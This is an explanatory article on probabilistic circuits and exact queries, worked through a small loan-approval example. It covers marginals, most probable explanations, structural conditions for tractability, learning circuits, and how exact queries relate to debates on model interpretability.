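# Interpretability of tractable probabilistic models: exact queries compared with explanations of neural networks

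## What it means to understand a model by asking it questions

A probabilistic model assigns probabilities to the possible states of some part of the world, such as a patient's illnesses or the traffic on a city's streets. Many such models are easy to write down, but calculating the probability of a single event can require adding up more numbers than any computer could process, so the people who built the model rely on estimates. Designers of tractable probabilistic models restrict the model's form so that a computer can answer certain questions exactly and quickly. The main family today is the probabilistic circuit, a graph of simple distributions, products and weighted sums.

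Exact queries offer an unusual way to study a model. Without reading the parameters, a person can ask "how likely is approval for an applicant on a low income?" and get the exact probability under the model's distribution. The model's "belief" here is just the probability it assigns to an event, which doesn't imply that the model has a mind. An exact answer does not establish that the person understands the model or that the model describes the world accurately.

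### Joint, marginal and conditional probabilities

Suppose a lender keeps records with three yes/no variables. G is 1 if the applicant belongs to group 1, H is 1 if the applicant has a high income, and L is 1 if the lender approved the loan. The joint distribution gives a probability to every combination of values of the three variables, so it can be written as a table with eight rows.

| G | H | L | Probability |
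|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.3048 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.0552 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.1392 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1008 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.0812 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.0588 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.0548 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2052 |

A marginal is the probability that some of the variables take particular values, whatever the values of the others. The overall approval rate, P(L=1), is the sum of the four rows in which L is 1, which is 0.3048 + 0.1392 + 0.0812 + 0.0548 = 0.58. A conditional is the probability of some values given others, and it is a ratio of two marginals. For example, the two rows with H=1 and L=1 add up to 0.386, so the share of approved applicants who have a high income is 0.386 / 0.58, or about 0.67.

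Peharz (2026), in *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)*, builds all of probabilistic reasoning from these two operations. He describes marginalizing as accounting for what one does not know and conditioning as injecting what one has observed, and notes that their order does not affect the result. The loan table illustrates this consistency. The approval rate is 0.772 among applicants with high incomes and 0.388 among the rest. Each group contains half of the applicants, so the overall rate is the average of the two, which is 0.58 again. Answers computed from one joint distribution are always consistent with each other because they are all sums over the same rows.

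A query is any quantity computed from the distribution, and some are not sums. The most probable explanation, for example, is the most likely assignment of values to the unobserved variables given the observed ones. For an approved loan, it is G=1 and H=1, because that row has the highest probability (0.3048) of the four with L=1.

Much of machine learning does not model the joint distribution. A lender who only wants predictions would train a classifier, which takes G and H and returns a probability for L. If it matched the table perfectly, it would return 0.847 for a high earner in group 1, 0.211 for a low earner outside it, and 0.58 for each of the other two combinations. These outputs do not determine how group and income are related. In the table, 60% of group 1 has a high income, against 35% of everyone else. If 50% of both groups had a high income and the approval probability for each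 combination stayed the same, the classifier would still be exactly right.

The classifier alone doesn't determine even the overall approval rate. That rate is the average of the classifier's outputs, weighted by how common each combination of G and H is, so without those weights it could lie anywhere between 0.211 and 0.847. More generally, Peharz points out that a network trained to predict a label from features estimates one conditional distribution, which can't be meaningfully used to predict some features from others while ignoring the label. Predicting features that way requires the joint distribution.

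Each added yes/no variable doubles the size of the joint table, so n variables need 2^n rows. Twenty variables need 1,048,576 rows, and computing a marginal for one of them means adding up half of those. Real applications use many more variables. COMPAS, a proprietary score used in US courts to predict whether a person will be arrested again, requires more than 130 factors, according to Rudin (2018) in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. If each were a yes/no variable, the table would have about 10^39 rows. The rules for answering a question would be as simple as they were with eight rows, but the table would be too large for anyone to apply them.

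### Tractability belongs to a pair

People therefore need a model that is much smaller than the table but can still give the same answers. Choi, Vergari and Van den Broeck give the standard definition in *Probabilistic Circuits* (2020). A class of queries Q is tractable on a class of models M if a computer can answer every query q in Q on every model m in M in time O(poly(|m|)), meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the model. For a circuit, the size is the number of edges in the graph. The answer must also match the model's distribution exactly, which rules out much of modern machine learning, including variational autoencoders, neural networks that generate data and have a well-defined density that nobody can compute exactly.

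Under this definition, tractability depends on the query as well as the model. In a Bayesian network, for example, each variable has a small table of its probabilities given a few other variables, its parents in a graph. The probability of a complete record is the product of one entry from each table, so computing it takes time linear in the number of variables. Computing a marginal requires summing over all the unobserved variables, which for Bayesian networks in general is #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. Finding the most probable explanation is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method is known for that either. Choi and colleagues call the set of query classes that a model class can handle its tractable band, and Bayesian networks have a narrow one.

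Queries do not have a single order from easy to hard that holds for every model. *Learning Tractable Probabilistic Models*, a set of tutorial slides by Domingos and Lowd, describes networks of yes/no variables in which neighbours tend to take the same value, a common model for dividing an image into regions. In these networks, the most likely complete state can be found in polynomial time, but computing marginal probabilities is intractable. Someone who hears that a model is tractable should therefore first ask which queries it can answer efficiently.

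The definition of tractability measures query time against the size of the model. Adding up a table's rows takes time linear in the table's size, so the full loan table is tractable for every query above, and so is a table with 10^39 rows, which is far too large to store. Tractability is therefore useful only when the model is also compact. Bayesian networks are often compact but hard to query. Circuits can be both compact and tractable for many distributions, though Peharz concedes that some distributions with a compact intractable model may need an exponentially larger circuit.

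### What "interpretable" might mean

For tractable models, one could make the bold claim that a model is interpretable to the extent that it can exactly answer any question in a stated class. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) seem to assume something similar in *Neural Probabilistic Circuits* when they call their architecture "inherently transparent". The architecture passes a neural network's outputs to a circuit. To further demonstrate its interpretability, they answer queries by computing most probable explanations and counterfactual explanations.

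The closest formal version of this idea comes from *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020). It defines an explainability query as a question about what a model does on a given input. One class of models is "more c-interpretable" than another with respect to a query if the query falls in a lower complexity class for the first than for the second. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) applies this definition to generalized additive models, which add up a separate function of each feature. It finds that their place in the ranking depends on whether the inputs are continuous or discrete, a difference that does not arise for decision trees or neural networks.

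The claim is attractive partly because it can be checked, since whether marginals are tractable on a class of circuits is a matter for proof. By contrast, Lipton (2016) complained in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that papers kept declaring models interpretable without defining the term, which gave their claims a "quasi-scientific character". *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still describes the concept as ill-defined.

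People who ask for an interpretable model usually want one they can read, which is different from one that is easy to query. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) covers decision trees, decision lists and decision sets, which people can read directly, and shows that some kinds of explanation are computationally prohibitive even for these models. Conversely, a circuit with millions of edges can return exact marginals but is too large for anyone to read through.

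Lipton splits transparency, the sense in which a person understands how a model works, into three notions.

A model is simulatable if a person could take the input and the parameters and step through every calculation in a reasonable time. The eight-row loan table is simulatable, since anyone can add four numbers, but a table over twenty variables is not, and neither is a large circuit. A tractable model need not be simulatable, because polynomial time bounds a computer's work, not a person's. Lipton notes that human patience is limited enough that people could disagree about what counts as a reasonable time by only a few orders of magnitude. He also allows that a decision tree may be enormous while a single prediction follows one short path through it. This applies less to circuits, since the usual way of computing a marginal passes through the whole graph.

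A model is decomposable in Lipton's sense if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. (In the circuit literature, decomposability is instead a condition on product nodes, unrelated to human readers.) A full table meets this standard very well at any size, because every entry is the probability of one fully described kind of record. A compact circuit loses this advantage because its weights belong to combinations that the training procedure or the designer chose, and these need not match anything a loan officer would recognize. Where they do seem to match, a sceptic can answer that the resemblance comes only from the labels attached to them. Tractability alone does not settle whether a model is decomposable in Lipton's sense.

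Algorithmic transparency concerns the learning procedure. One can prove that training a linear model converges to a unique solution, but not that training a deep network does. Fast, exact queries on a finished model do not guarantee anything about how training produced it. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* cites Lipton's framework but defines algorithmic transparency differently, as having the whole mathematical process from input to output open to scrutiny. Circuits easily meet this definition, but it is a weak test because any neural network with published weights meets it too.

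Querying fits better under Lipton's other heading, post-hoc interpretation, which he summarizes as "what else can the model tell me?" Choi and colleagues similarly describe a probabilistic model as "a black box that we can ask questions". Lipton distrusted a lot of post-hoc work because a plausible explanation can be false. For example, if one network is trained to act and another to describe its strategy, the descriptions may sound right but not match what the first network does. Exact queries avoid that particular risk. They also lie somewhat outside his survey, which dealt mainly with supervised learning and said little about models of a whole joint distribution.

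Rudin strongly objects to explaining a black box with a second model that imitates it. "Explanations must be wrong," she writes, because an imitation with perfect fidelity would make the original unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the user does not know when. An explanation can also match the predictions and still mislead. ProPublica, a news organization, fitted a linear model that included race to COMPAS scores and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin answers that COMPAS appears to be nonlinear and may not depend on race except through race's correlations with age and criminal history.

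This objection does not apply to a query on a tractable model, because the answer is computed from the model's own parameters by the rules of probability, without a second model. This advantage is probably the best single argument for the claim.

Answering queries exactly is not enough for a circuit to fully meet Rudin's recommendations. She wants models "constrained in model form" so that they are useful to someone or respect what is known about the domain. For structured data, she often measures interpretability by sparsity, since people can handle only about seven things at once. She also proposes calling many explanations summary statistics instead. That term fits a marginal such as P(L=1) = 0.58, which is exactly true of the loan model but doesn't explain why any particular applicant got a loan. Queries about a single applicant can come closer to explaining that.

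Some probabilistic models may be interpretable for reasons other than their ability to answer queries exactly. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) raises the possibility that most of applied Bayesian statistics counts as interpretable, because its models have to follow an interpretable generative process, which is an account of how the data came about. A small Bayesian network that a doctor drew by hand would qualify on this basis, even if its marginals were intractable.

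None of these senses of interpretability guarantees that a model is right. Lipton describes a model trained to predict death from pneumonia that assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. The pattern in the records was real, because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively and more of them survived. If the model had been tractable, an exact query would have returned the lower risk, and any doctor could have easily understood the answer. But a hospital that used the model to decide who needed care first would have held back the treatment that lowered these patients' risk.

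### From Bayesian networks to probabilistic circuits

Hidden Markov models, Kalman filters and tree-shaped distributions all date from the 1960s and allow efficient exact inference, but they can express only fairly simple dependencies. Judea Pearl's work on Bayesian networks in the 1980s made much richer models possible, but the computation needed for exact inference in them grows exponentially with the treewidth of the graph, a measure of how far it is from being a tree. In 2003 Adnan Darwiche represented the sums and products used in this inference as an arithmetic circuit, whose size determines how much computation is needed. *Sum-Product Networks* (Poon and Domingos, 2012), first presented at a conference in 2011, removed the need to start from a Bayesian network by learning a model already in efficiently computable form. Related proposals followed over the next few years, including cutset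 networks and probabilistic sentential decision diagrams, each with its own notation. In October 2020 Choi and colleagues brought them together under the name "probabilistic circuits", which stuck, in a manuscript they still list as unfinished. Peharz describes circuits as a "lingua franca" for tractable modelling and insists that they are not a new class of model but a common syntax in which one can see which structural constraint makes which query tractable.

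## How a probabilistic circuit computes its answers

A circuit small enough to run by hand reproduces all eight rows of the loan table. It models the applicants as a mixture of two kinds, A and B, with group, income and approval independent within each kind.

| Kind | Share of applicants | P(G=1) | P(H=1) | P(L=1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

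To find the probability that an applicant belongs to group 1, has a high income and got the loan, the circuit multiplies the three probabilities for each kind of applicant, weights each product by that kind's share, and adds the results: 0.6 × (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9) + 0.4 × (0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1) = 0.3024 + 0.0024 = 0.3048. This matches the top row of the loan table. The other seven rows use the same calculation, with each probability subtracted from 1 where its variable is 0. For example, 1 − 0.8 replaces 0.8 where G is 0.

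### Input, product and sum nodes

A probabilistic circuit represents this calculation as a graph with three types of node. An input node holds a simple distribution, usually over one variable, and returns the probability of that variable's value. A product node multiplies the values it receives. A sum node multiplies each value it receives by a non-negative weight and adds the results. The loan circuit has six input nodes, two product nodes (one for each kind of applicant) and one sum node with weights 0.6 and 0.4. The sum node is the root, which outputs the answer. Three edges lead into each product node and two into the sum node, so the circuit's size, measured by its number of edges, is 8.

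A computer evaluates the circuit from the inputs to the root and stores each node's value. In larger circuits one node can feed several others, but the computer calculates its value only once, so the time needed grows in proportion to the number of edges. With 20 variables and still only two kinds of applicant, the circuit would have 42 edges, while the table would have 1,048,576 rows. Two kinds could capture few of the dependencies among 20 variables, so a realistic circuit would need many more nodes.

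The inputs of a product node can themselves be sums, and this nesting can continue for many levels. Choi and colleagues give an example with four variables and nine sum nodes. Keeping only one input at each sum node reduces the circuit to one product of input distributions, and there are 32 ways to do this. The circuit therefore computes the same function as a flat mixture of 32 products. In larger circuits, the number of these products can grow exponentially with the number of variables while the graph stays small, so a circuit can replace a table that would be too large to store.

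The circuit as a whole can represent dependence between variables, even though its product nodes assume independence. In the loan circuit, 44.4% of applicants are both in group 1 and approved. If G and L were independent, the figure would be 0.60 × 0.58, or 34.8%. The dependence comes from the sum node. Applicants in group 1 are more likely to be of kind A, and applicants of kind A usually get the loan. An applicant's kind is a latent variable, which means it is part of the model but not in the lender's records.

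The nodes in a circuit's graph are operations rather than variables, and the edges show the order in which to carry them out, so anyone used to Bayesian networks could easily misread the graph. For this reason, Choi and colleagues say that circuits are not graphical models in the classical sense and describe them as neural networks with unusual units.

### How a sum passes down to the inputs

The scope of a node is the set of variables it depends on. An input node's scope is the variable or variables of its distribution, and any other node's scope is the union of its inputs' scopes. In the loan circuit, each of the six input nodes has scope {G}, {H} or {L}, and the other three nodes have scope {G, H, L}.

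Two conditions on scopes make marginals easy to compute. A product node is decomposable if no variable is in the scope of more than one of its inputs. A sum node is smooth if all its inputs have the same scope. A circuit is decomposable if all its product nodes are, and smooth if all its sum nodes are. The loan circuit is both decomposable and smooth.

Suppose that someone wants to sum out H. Write A(g,h,l) and B(g,h,l) for the values of the two product nodes. The marginal is the root's value added up over both values of h, and regrouping the terms gives

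Σ_h [0.6·A(g,h,l) + 0.4·B(g,h,l)] = 0.6·Σ_h A(g,h,l) + 0.4·Σ_h B(g,h,l).

The sum over h has now moved past the sum node. The next step is to move it past the product nodes. A(g,h,l) is a product of three inputs, a1(g)·a2(h)·a3(l), and decomposability ensures that only one of them depends on h. The other two are constant factors, so they come outside:

Σ_h a1(g)·a2(h)·a3(l) = a1(g)·a3(l)·[a2(0) + a2(1)].

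The bracket equals 0.3 + 0.7 = 1, so to sum out H, the input nodes for H return 1 instead of the probability of a particular value. The rest of the circuit works as before. In a deeper circuit, these two steps repeat at each level until the sum reaches the inputs.

To compute the approval rate P(L=1), one sets the inputs for G and H to 1. Product A becomes 1 × 1 × 0.9 = 0.9, product B becomes 1 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.1, and the root returns 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. Adding four rows of the table gave the same figure.

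For continuous variables, the sum becomes an integral, which moves down the circuit in the same way. If the lender recorded income in pounds, an input node could return the probability that income falls in a given range, and the same pass would give the probability of approval together with an income between, say, £30,000 and £40,000. This only requires input distributions whose marginals are easy to compute. Distributions over a single variable qualify, and so do Gaussians over several variables, where one deletes the unwanted variables' entries from the mean and the covariance matrix. Neural generative models generally lack this structure because they pass many variables together through non-linear functions.

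Without decomposability, summing out a variable by setting its inputs to 1 can give the wrong answer. Suppose a product node multiplies two distributions over H, one with P(H=1) = 0.7 and the other with P(H=1) = 0.2. Summing the product over both values of H gives 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.38, but setting both inputs to 1 gives 1.

A circuit that is not smooth is easier to repair. Suppose product B lost its input for H. Summing over h should then count B twice, once for each value, but the pass counts it only once, so the answer is too small. Giving B a new input that returns 1 for either value of H, and therefore 2 when H is summed out, fixes this. Choi and colleagues note that such repairs take polynomial time for discrete variables. For a continuous variable with no upper or lower limit, a constant input might have an infinite integral, but Peharz points out that in that case the original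 circuit did not represent a valid distribution. He calls smoothness "a bit of a cosmetic property" compared with decomposability.

Choi and colleagues also prove a converse, that a circuit structure must be smooth and decomposable if a single pass gives the right marginals whatever the circuit's parameters. The theorem covers only this algorithm, so another fast method might still compute particular marginals on a circuit without these properties.

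A conditional probability takes two passes through the circuit because it is a ratio of two marginals. For P(L=1 | G=1), the first pass sums out H by setting all its inputs to 1, which gives P(G=1, L=1) = 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.444. The second pass sums out both H and L in the same way and gives P(G=1) = 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60. The answer is 0.444 / 0.60 = 0.74.

Someone who has many questions about group 1 can instead build a new circuit for the conditional distribution. Peharz shows that the graph stays the same and only the sum weights and the inputs change. Each new weight is the old one multiplied by the probability of the observation under that branch, rescaled so that the weights at each node add up to 1. Given G=1, the loan circuit's weights become 0.48 / 0.60 = 0.8 and 0.12 / 0.60 = 0.2, and the inputs for G become 1. The approval rate is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2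 × 0.1 = 0.74, as before. The new weight of 0.8 is also the probability that an applicant in group 1 is of kind A.

Smoothness and decomposability are also enough to compute exact means and covariances. The covariance at a sum node is the average covariance within its branches plus the covariance due to differences between their means. In the loan circuit, G and L have zero covariance within each kind of applicant. The means of G and L are 0.8 and 0.9 for kind A and 0.3 and 0.1 for kind B, and these differences account for the whole covariance of 0.096. The table gives the same result, 0.444 − 0.60 × 0.58 = 0.096.

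### The most probable explanation and determinism

Finding the most probable explanation requires maximizing instead of summing. Maxima are as easy to compute as sums at a decomposable product node. Its factors are never negative and share no variables, so one can maximize each factor separately and multiply the results. In product A, the most likely values are G=1, H=1 and L=1, which give 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.504. In product B, the most likely values are all 0, which give 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9, also 0.504.

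Sum nodes cause the difficulty. If the root takes its usual weighted sum of these two maxima, it returns 0.6 × 0.504 + 0.4 × 0.504 = 0.504. This is far higher than the probability of any row in the table, because the calculation has added the probability of one record under A to that of a different record under B. Choi and colleagues give a similar example with a mixture of two Gaussians, where the sum of the maxima is 0.212 but the true maximum of the density is 0.161.

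A better shortcut replaces each sum node with a node that returns the largest of its weighted inputs. The loan circuit then compares 0.6 × 0.504 = 0.3024 with 0.4 × 0.504 = 0.2016 and returns 0.3024. Following the larger branch back to the inputs gives the record 111 (G=1, H=1, L=1). This is the right record, but its true probability is 0.3048. The shortcut leaves out the 0.0024 probability that an applicant is of kind B and has the same record.

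The number 0.3024 is the exact probability that an applicant has the record 111 and is of kind A, the most likely combination of record and kind. But the lender asked only about the record. Answering that question requires summing out the applicant's kind before taking the maximum, because reversing the order can change the answer.

The shortcut can also find the wrong record. For example, a circuit over L alone might have three kinds of applicant, with shares of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Applicants of the largest kind always get the loan, and the others never do. Refusal has a probability of 0.6, but the shortcut returns approval because it compares the three shares separately, and 0.4 is the largest.

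Determinism rules out these errors. A sum node is deterministic if, for any complete record, at most one of its inputs is non-zero. Adding the inputs is then the same as taking the largest, because all the others are 0, so the shortcut is exact. The loan circuit is not deterministic, since products A and B both give every record a positive probability.

Splitting on variables that are in the records gives a deterministic circuit for the same table. The root splits on L, with weight 0.58 for L=1 and 0.42 for L=0. Under each branch, another sum node splits on G, and in each of the four resulting cases an input node gives the distribution of H. No applicant is both approved and refused, or both inside and outside group 1, so at most one branch of each sum node is non-zero. Replacing the sums with maxima now gives 0.58 × 0.7655 × 0.6865 = 0.3048, where 0.7655 is P(G=1 | L=1) and 0.6865 is P(H=1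 | G=1, L=1). This circuit has 18 edges instead of 8, and in general the number of branches doubles with each variable the circuit splits on, unless some branches can share nodes.

Choi and colleagues prove that the shortcut gives the right maximum for all parameters only if the circuit is deterministic. A different algorithm is unlikely to do much better, because finding the maximum is NP-hard for circuits without determinism (Wang, Van den Broeck and colleagues, *A Compositional Atlas for Algebraic Circuits*, 2024).

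For continuous variables, even an exact most probable explanation can be a value that the variable is almost never near. Peharz describes a density with 99.9% of its probability in a broad peak around −10 and 0.1% in an extremely narrow peak at 9. The narrow peak is about four times as high, so the most probable explanation is 9. The mean is −9.981, which most people would consider a much better guess. Peharz doesn't regard this as a flaw in the query, because the maximum is the best choice for someone who is rewarded only for an almost exact guess. The mean or the median is more suitable for someone who would be satisfied with a close guess.

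### Queries that need more structure

People often want the most likely values of only some of the variables. To answer this query, called marginal MAP (maximum a posteriori), one sums out the other variables and then maximizes over the ones of interest. The result can differ from the corresponding part of the most probable explanation. In the loan table, the most probable explanation for the whole record includes a high income, but exactly half of the applicants have a high income, so neither value of H is more likely on its own.

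Marginal MAP is harder because summing out a variable can destroy determinism. In the 18-edge circuit, only the value of L distinguishes the root's two branches. Summing out L leaves both branches with a positive probability for every combination of G and H, so the root is no longer deterministic. Wang and colleagues therefore also require determinism with respect to the maximized variables. At every sum node that depends on any of those variables, their values alone must rule out all but one of the node's inputs. The 18-edge circuit satisfies this condition for L, and for L and G together, but not for G alone or H alone.

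For a single yes/no variable this hardly matters, since one can compute both marginals and compare them. With 30 such variables, there are over a billion combinations to compare. To get a marginal MAP answer in one pass, the people who build the circuit therefore need to know which variables users will ask about.

Wang and colleagues also show that a published condition for a family of queries that includes marginal MAP was wrong. Their counterexample is the formula "X and Y, or X and not Y". The task is to choose the value of X for which the most values of Y satisfy the formula. If X is true, both values of Y satisfy it, so the answer is 2. The formula's circuit is deterministic because its two branches require different values of Y, and it meets the other published requirements. But the published algorithm returns 1 because it takes the maximum over branches that differ only in Y instead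 of adding them. Requiring determinism with respect to X rules out such cases.

Other queries combine a model with a second function, such as another model, a logical rule or a classifier. In *A Compositional Atlas of Tractable Circuit Operations for Probabilistic Inference* (2021), Vergari, Choi and colleagues break these queries into sums, products, quotients, powers, logarithms and exponentials. Each operation takes one or two circuits and returns another, and the last step sums or integrates over all the variables. For each operation, they prove what input structure is sufficient to compute it efficiently, what structure the resulting circuit has, and how hard the operation becomes without some of the conditions. A query is tractable if every operation produces a circuit with the structure that the next step needs. *Compositional Probabilistic and Causal Inference using Tractable Circuit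 Models* (2023) later added maximization.

Multiplying two circuits requires another property. A circuit is structured-decomposable if all product nodes with the same scope divide it in the same way. For example, if one product node splits {G, H, L} into {G} and {H, L}, another cannot split it into {H} and {G, L}. Two circuits are compatible if their product nodes match in this way.

A computer can multiply compatible circuits one level at a time. Where both circuits have a product node, it multiplies the parts that cover the same variables. Where both have a sum node, it multiplies every input of one by every input of the other. The result can have as many edges as the two circuits' sizes multiplied together. If the product nodes divide the variables differently, the parts don't match, and computing the product as a decomposable circuit is #P-hard, even if each circuit is deterministic and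 structured-decomposable on its own.

In the loan circuit, for example, the product nodes split the variables completely, so one can regroup their inputs to match any other decomposable circuit. Multiplying the circuit by itself gives a sum of four products: A with A, A with B, B with A, and B with B. Summing over all records then gives 0.1164 + 0.0125 + 0.0517 = 0.1806, where the middle term covers both mixed products. This is the probability that two applicants drawn at random have identical records. Squaring the probabilities in the table's eight rows and adding them gives the same number.

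The probability of a logical event is another product followed by a sum. Suppose the lender wants to know how often a high earner is refused or a low earner is approved. The lender writes this event as a circuit that returns 1 when H and L differ and 0 otherwise, multiplies it by the loan circuit and sums over all records. The two cases add up to 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.34 for A and 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 for B, so the answer is 0.6 × 0.34 + 0.4 × 0.26 = 0.308. Replacing the event with a classifier gives the classifier's average output over the model's distribution. Vergari and colleagues show that this works for decision trees and for ensembles that add up the outputs of many trees.

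Queries that take logarithms of probabilities, such as Shannon entropy, depend on determinism. Entropy measures how unpredictable a record is, and it equals the average of −log p(x) over records drawn from the model. At the root of the 8-edge loan circuit, this means taking the logarithm of the sum 0.6·A + 0.4·B, which does not split into separate logarithms of A and B. In a deterministic circuit only one term is non-zero, so the logarithm of the sum is the logarithm of that term. Products are not a problem in any circuit, because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms. The 18-edge circuit is deterministic, so it can compute the entropy in time proportional to its size. The entropy is about 2.72 bits, compared with 3 bits if all eight records were equally likely.

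Comparing two models combines several of these operations. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from model p to model q is the average of log(p(x)/q(x)) over records drawn from p, and it is zero when the two distributions are the same. Computing it involves dividing p by q, taking the logarithm, multiplying the result by p and summing over all records. Dividing and multiplying require compatible circuits, while taking reciprocals and logarithms requires deterministic ones. A lender with one model for last year's applicants and another for this year's would therefore need circuits with both properties to compute the divergence between them. Compatibility would be enough to compute the squared difference between the two models, summed over all records, because it uses only products and sums.

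The table lists sufficient conditions for answering each of these queries exactly in polynomial time. All the circuits in it are smooth and decomposable. The marginal MAP row follows Wang and colleagues, and the other rows follow Vergari and colleagues. "coNP-hard" means at least as hard as checking that a logical formula has no solution.

| Query | Example for the lender | Additional structure | Hardness without it |
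|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal MAP | Most likely group and income, with approval summed out | Determinism, also with respect to the maximized variables | NP-hard without determinism, even if no variable is summed out |
| Probability of a logical event | Chance that income and approval disagree | Event written as a circuit compatible with the model | Multiplying incompatible circuits is #P-hard |
| Expectation of a function | Average output of a classifier | Function written as a circuit compatible with the model; none for means and covariances | Multiplying incompatible circuits is #P-hard |
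| Shannon entropy | How unpredictable a record is | Determinism | coNP-hard |
| Mutual information | How much income reveals about approval | Structured decomposability and determinism, with deterministic circuits for the marginals too | coNP-hard if the marginals have no compact deterministic circuit |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | How much this year's model differs from last year's | Compatibility, with both circuits deterministic | #P-hard without determinism |
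| Squared difference | The same comparison, using squares | Compatibility | #P-hard |

Mutual information requires such strict conditions for the same reason that marginal MAP does. It compares the joint distribution of two sets of variables with the product of their marginals, and summing out variables to obtain those marginals can make a deterministic circuit nondeterministic.

The hardness results concern the worst case over all circuits that lack the property, so a query may still be easy on a particular circuit. The loan circuit is not deterministic, for example, but anyone can compute its entropy from the eight rows. The conditions in the middle column are sufficient but not always necessary. Wang and colleagues point out that their general approach can require more structure than a specific query needs.

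Some operations remain difficult even with all this structure. The exponential of a circuit is #P-hard to compute in general, and determinism does not help because the exponential of a product does not split into exponentials of its factors. Adding two circuits is always easy, but making the result deterministic is NP-hard. A lender who averages two deterministic models can therefore still compute marginals but loses the guarantee of an exact most probable explanation. Vergari and colleagues also argue that their list of operations is essentially complete, because powers, logarithms and exponentials are the only continuous functions, apart from multiplication by a constant, that split over sums or products in the required way.

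They tested the method on deterministic, structured-decomposable circuits learned from 20 public datasets. Most queries took less than a second. The slowest, a Kullback–Leibler divergence on a dataset of DNA sequences, took about 65 seconds and produced a circuit with more than 3 million edges. Another group's program, written specifically for this divergence, was up to ten times faster on smaller circuits but took about 220 seconds on the DNA data. Multiplying two deterministic circuits usually gave a circuit only slightly larger than the bigger of the two, far below the theoretical limit, because many pairs of branches are never both non-zero, so they drop out.

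### Learning a circuit from data

A program usually learns both the circuit's structure and its weights from records. Choi and colleagues describe LearnSPN, a 2013 method that alternates two steps. It clusters the rows of the data into groups of similar records, which become the inputs of a sum node, and it tests whether the columns fall into independent sets, which become the inputs of a product node. With the lender's records, it would ideally separate kinds A and B, find that G, H and L are independent within each, and use the observed shares and frequencies as the circuit's parameters. If the structure is fixed, the program can learn the weights by gradient descent or by expectation-maximization, which repeatedly estimates which branch each record came from and then updates the weights to match. Both methods may settle on weights that are not the best overall, but if the circuit is deterministic,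 the program can compute the best-fitting weights directly. More recent systems treat circuits like other deep networks. For example, Peharz describes RAT-SPNs, which group many nodes into large blocks so that graphics processors can train them efficiently. Clustering does not guarantee determinism, so anyone who needs exact entropies or most probable explanations has to choose a learning method that enforces it.

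## Checking a whole model through its marginals and conditionals

Developers usually test a classifier on records held out from training and report how often its predictions are correct. In the loan example, the most accurate rule approves everyone except low earners outside group 1, and it matches the lender's decision for 73% of applicants. That figure measures only how well the rule predicts L from G and H. Held-out records come from the same source as the training records, so they share its faults. A circuit can answer many other questions exactly, so an examiner can compare its answers with the data and with what experts already know.

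### Questions for a trained model

The easiest check is to compare the model's marginals with frequencies in the data. The loan circuit gives P(H=1) = 0.5, so about half of the lender's records should show a high income. A mismatch can expose a coding error, a poorly fitted input distribution or a change in who applies. A classifier's accuracy may not reveal any of these, because a classifier does not model how common each income is. However, single-variable marginals do not measure dependence. A model that treated G, H and L as independent could match all three marginals and still omit the link between group and approval, so the examiner should also compare pairs of variables.

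In *Tensor Networks for Explainable Machine Learning in Cybersecurity*, Aizpurua, Palmer and Orús (2024) compared the marginals of a model of computer activity with observed frequencies. The security firm CounterCraft supplied 674,704 logged events, of which 1,007 belonged to attacks. The researchers described each event by 23 features and trained the model on the earliest 70% of the harmless events, so that attacks would later receive low probabilities. Their model is a matrix product state, a structure from quantum physics with one matrix for each value of each feature. To find an event's probability, they multiply the matrices for its values, add up the diagonal of the result, and square the absolute value of that sum. Like a circuit, this model gives exact marginals in polynomial time.

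For the feature that Aizpurua and colleagues plotted, the model's marginal was close to the observed frequencies but did not match them exactly. They attribute such gaps to correlations between features, and they found larger gaps for most of the features that were more strongly linked to the rest. This explanation is doubtful because a marginal sums out the other features. It would equal the frequency in the training data if the model fitted those data perfectly, however strong the correlations. The gaps more likely show where the model fits poorly, which this check should reveal.

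The examiner can also ask for conditionals whose answers an expert knows. A loan officer would expect high earners to get loans more often, and the circuit's probabilities of 0.772 for high earners and 0.388 for low earners are consistent with this. A doctor who asked the pneumonia model that Lipton described for the risk of death given asthma would have noticed that it was too low. Testing on held-out records would not have revealed the error, because they contained the same pattern.

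Such checks work only if experts recognize the variables. In the cybersecurity model, fixing feature 21 at 0 raises the probability that feature 1 is 0 from 0.54 to 0.78. But Aizpurua and colleagues identify these two features only by number, so a security analyst could not judge whether 0.78 is sensible.

Rare and unseen combinations need to be checked separately. Twenty yes/no variables have over a million combinations, so 50,000 records can cover at most 5% of them, but a circuit assigns a probability to every one. For combinations with no records, that probability comes from the circuit's structure, such as the assumption that group, income and approval are independent within each kind of applicant. Two circuits can fit the same records equally well and differ greatly on these combinations. Accuracy would hardly reflect the difference, because a combination with a probability of 1 in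 10,000 appears about once in a test set of 10,000. An examiner can query the circuit directly to check whether an impossible combination has a positive probability, or whether a rare but plausible one has a probability near zero.

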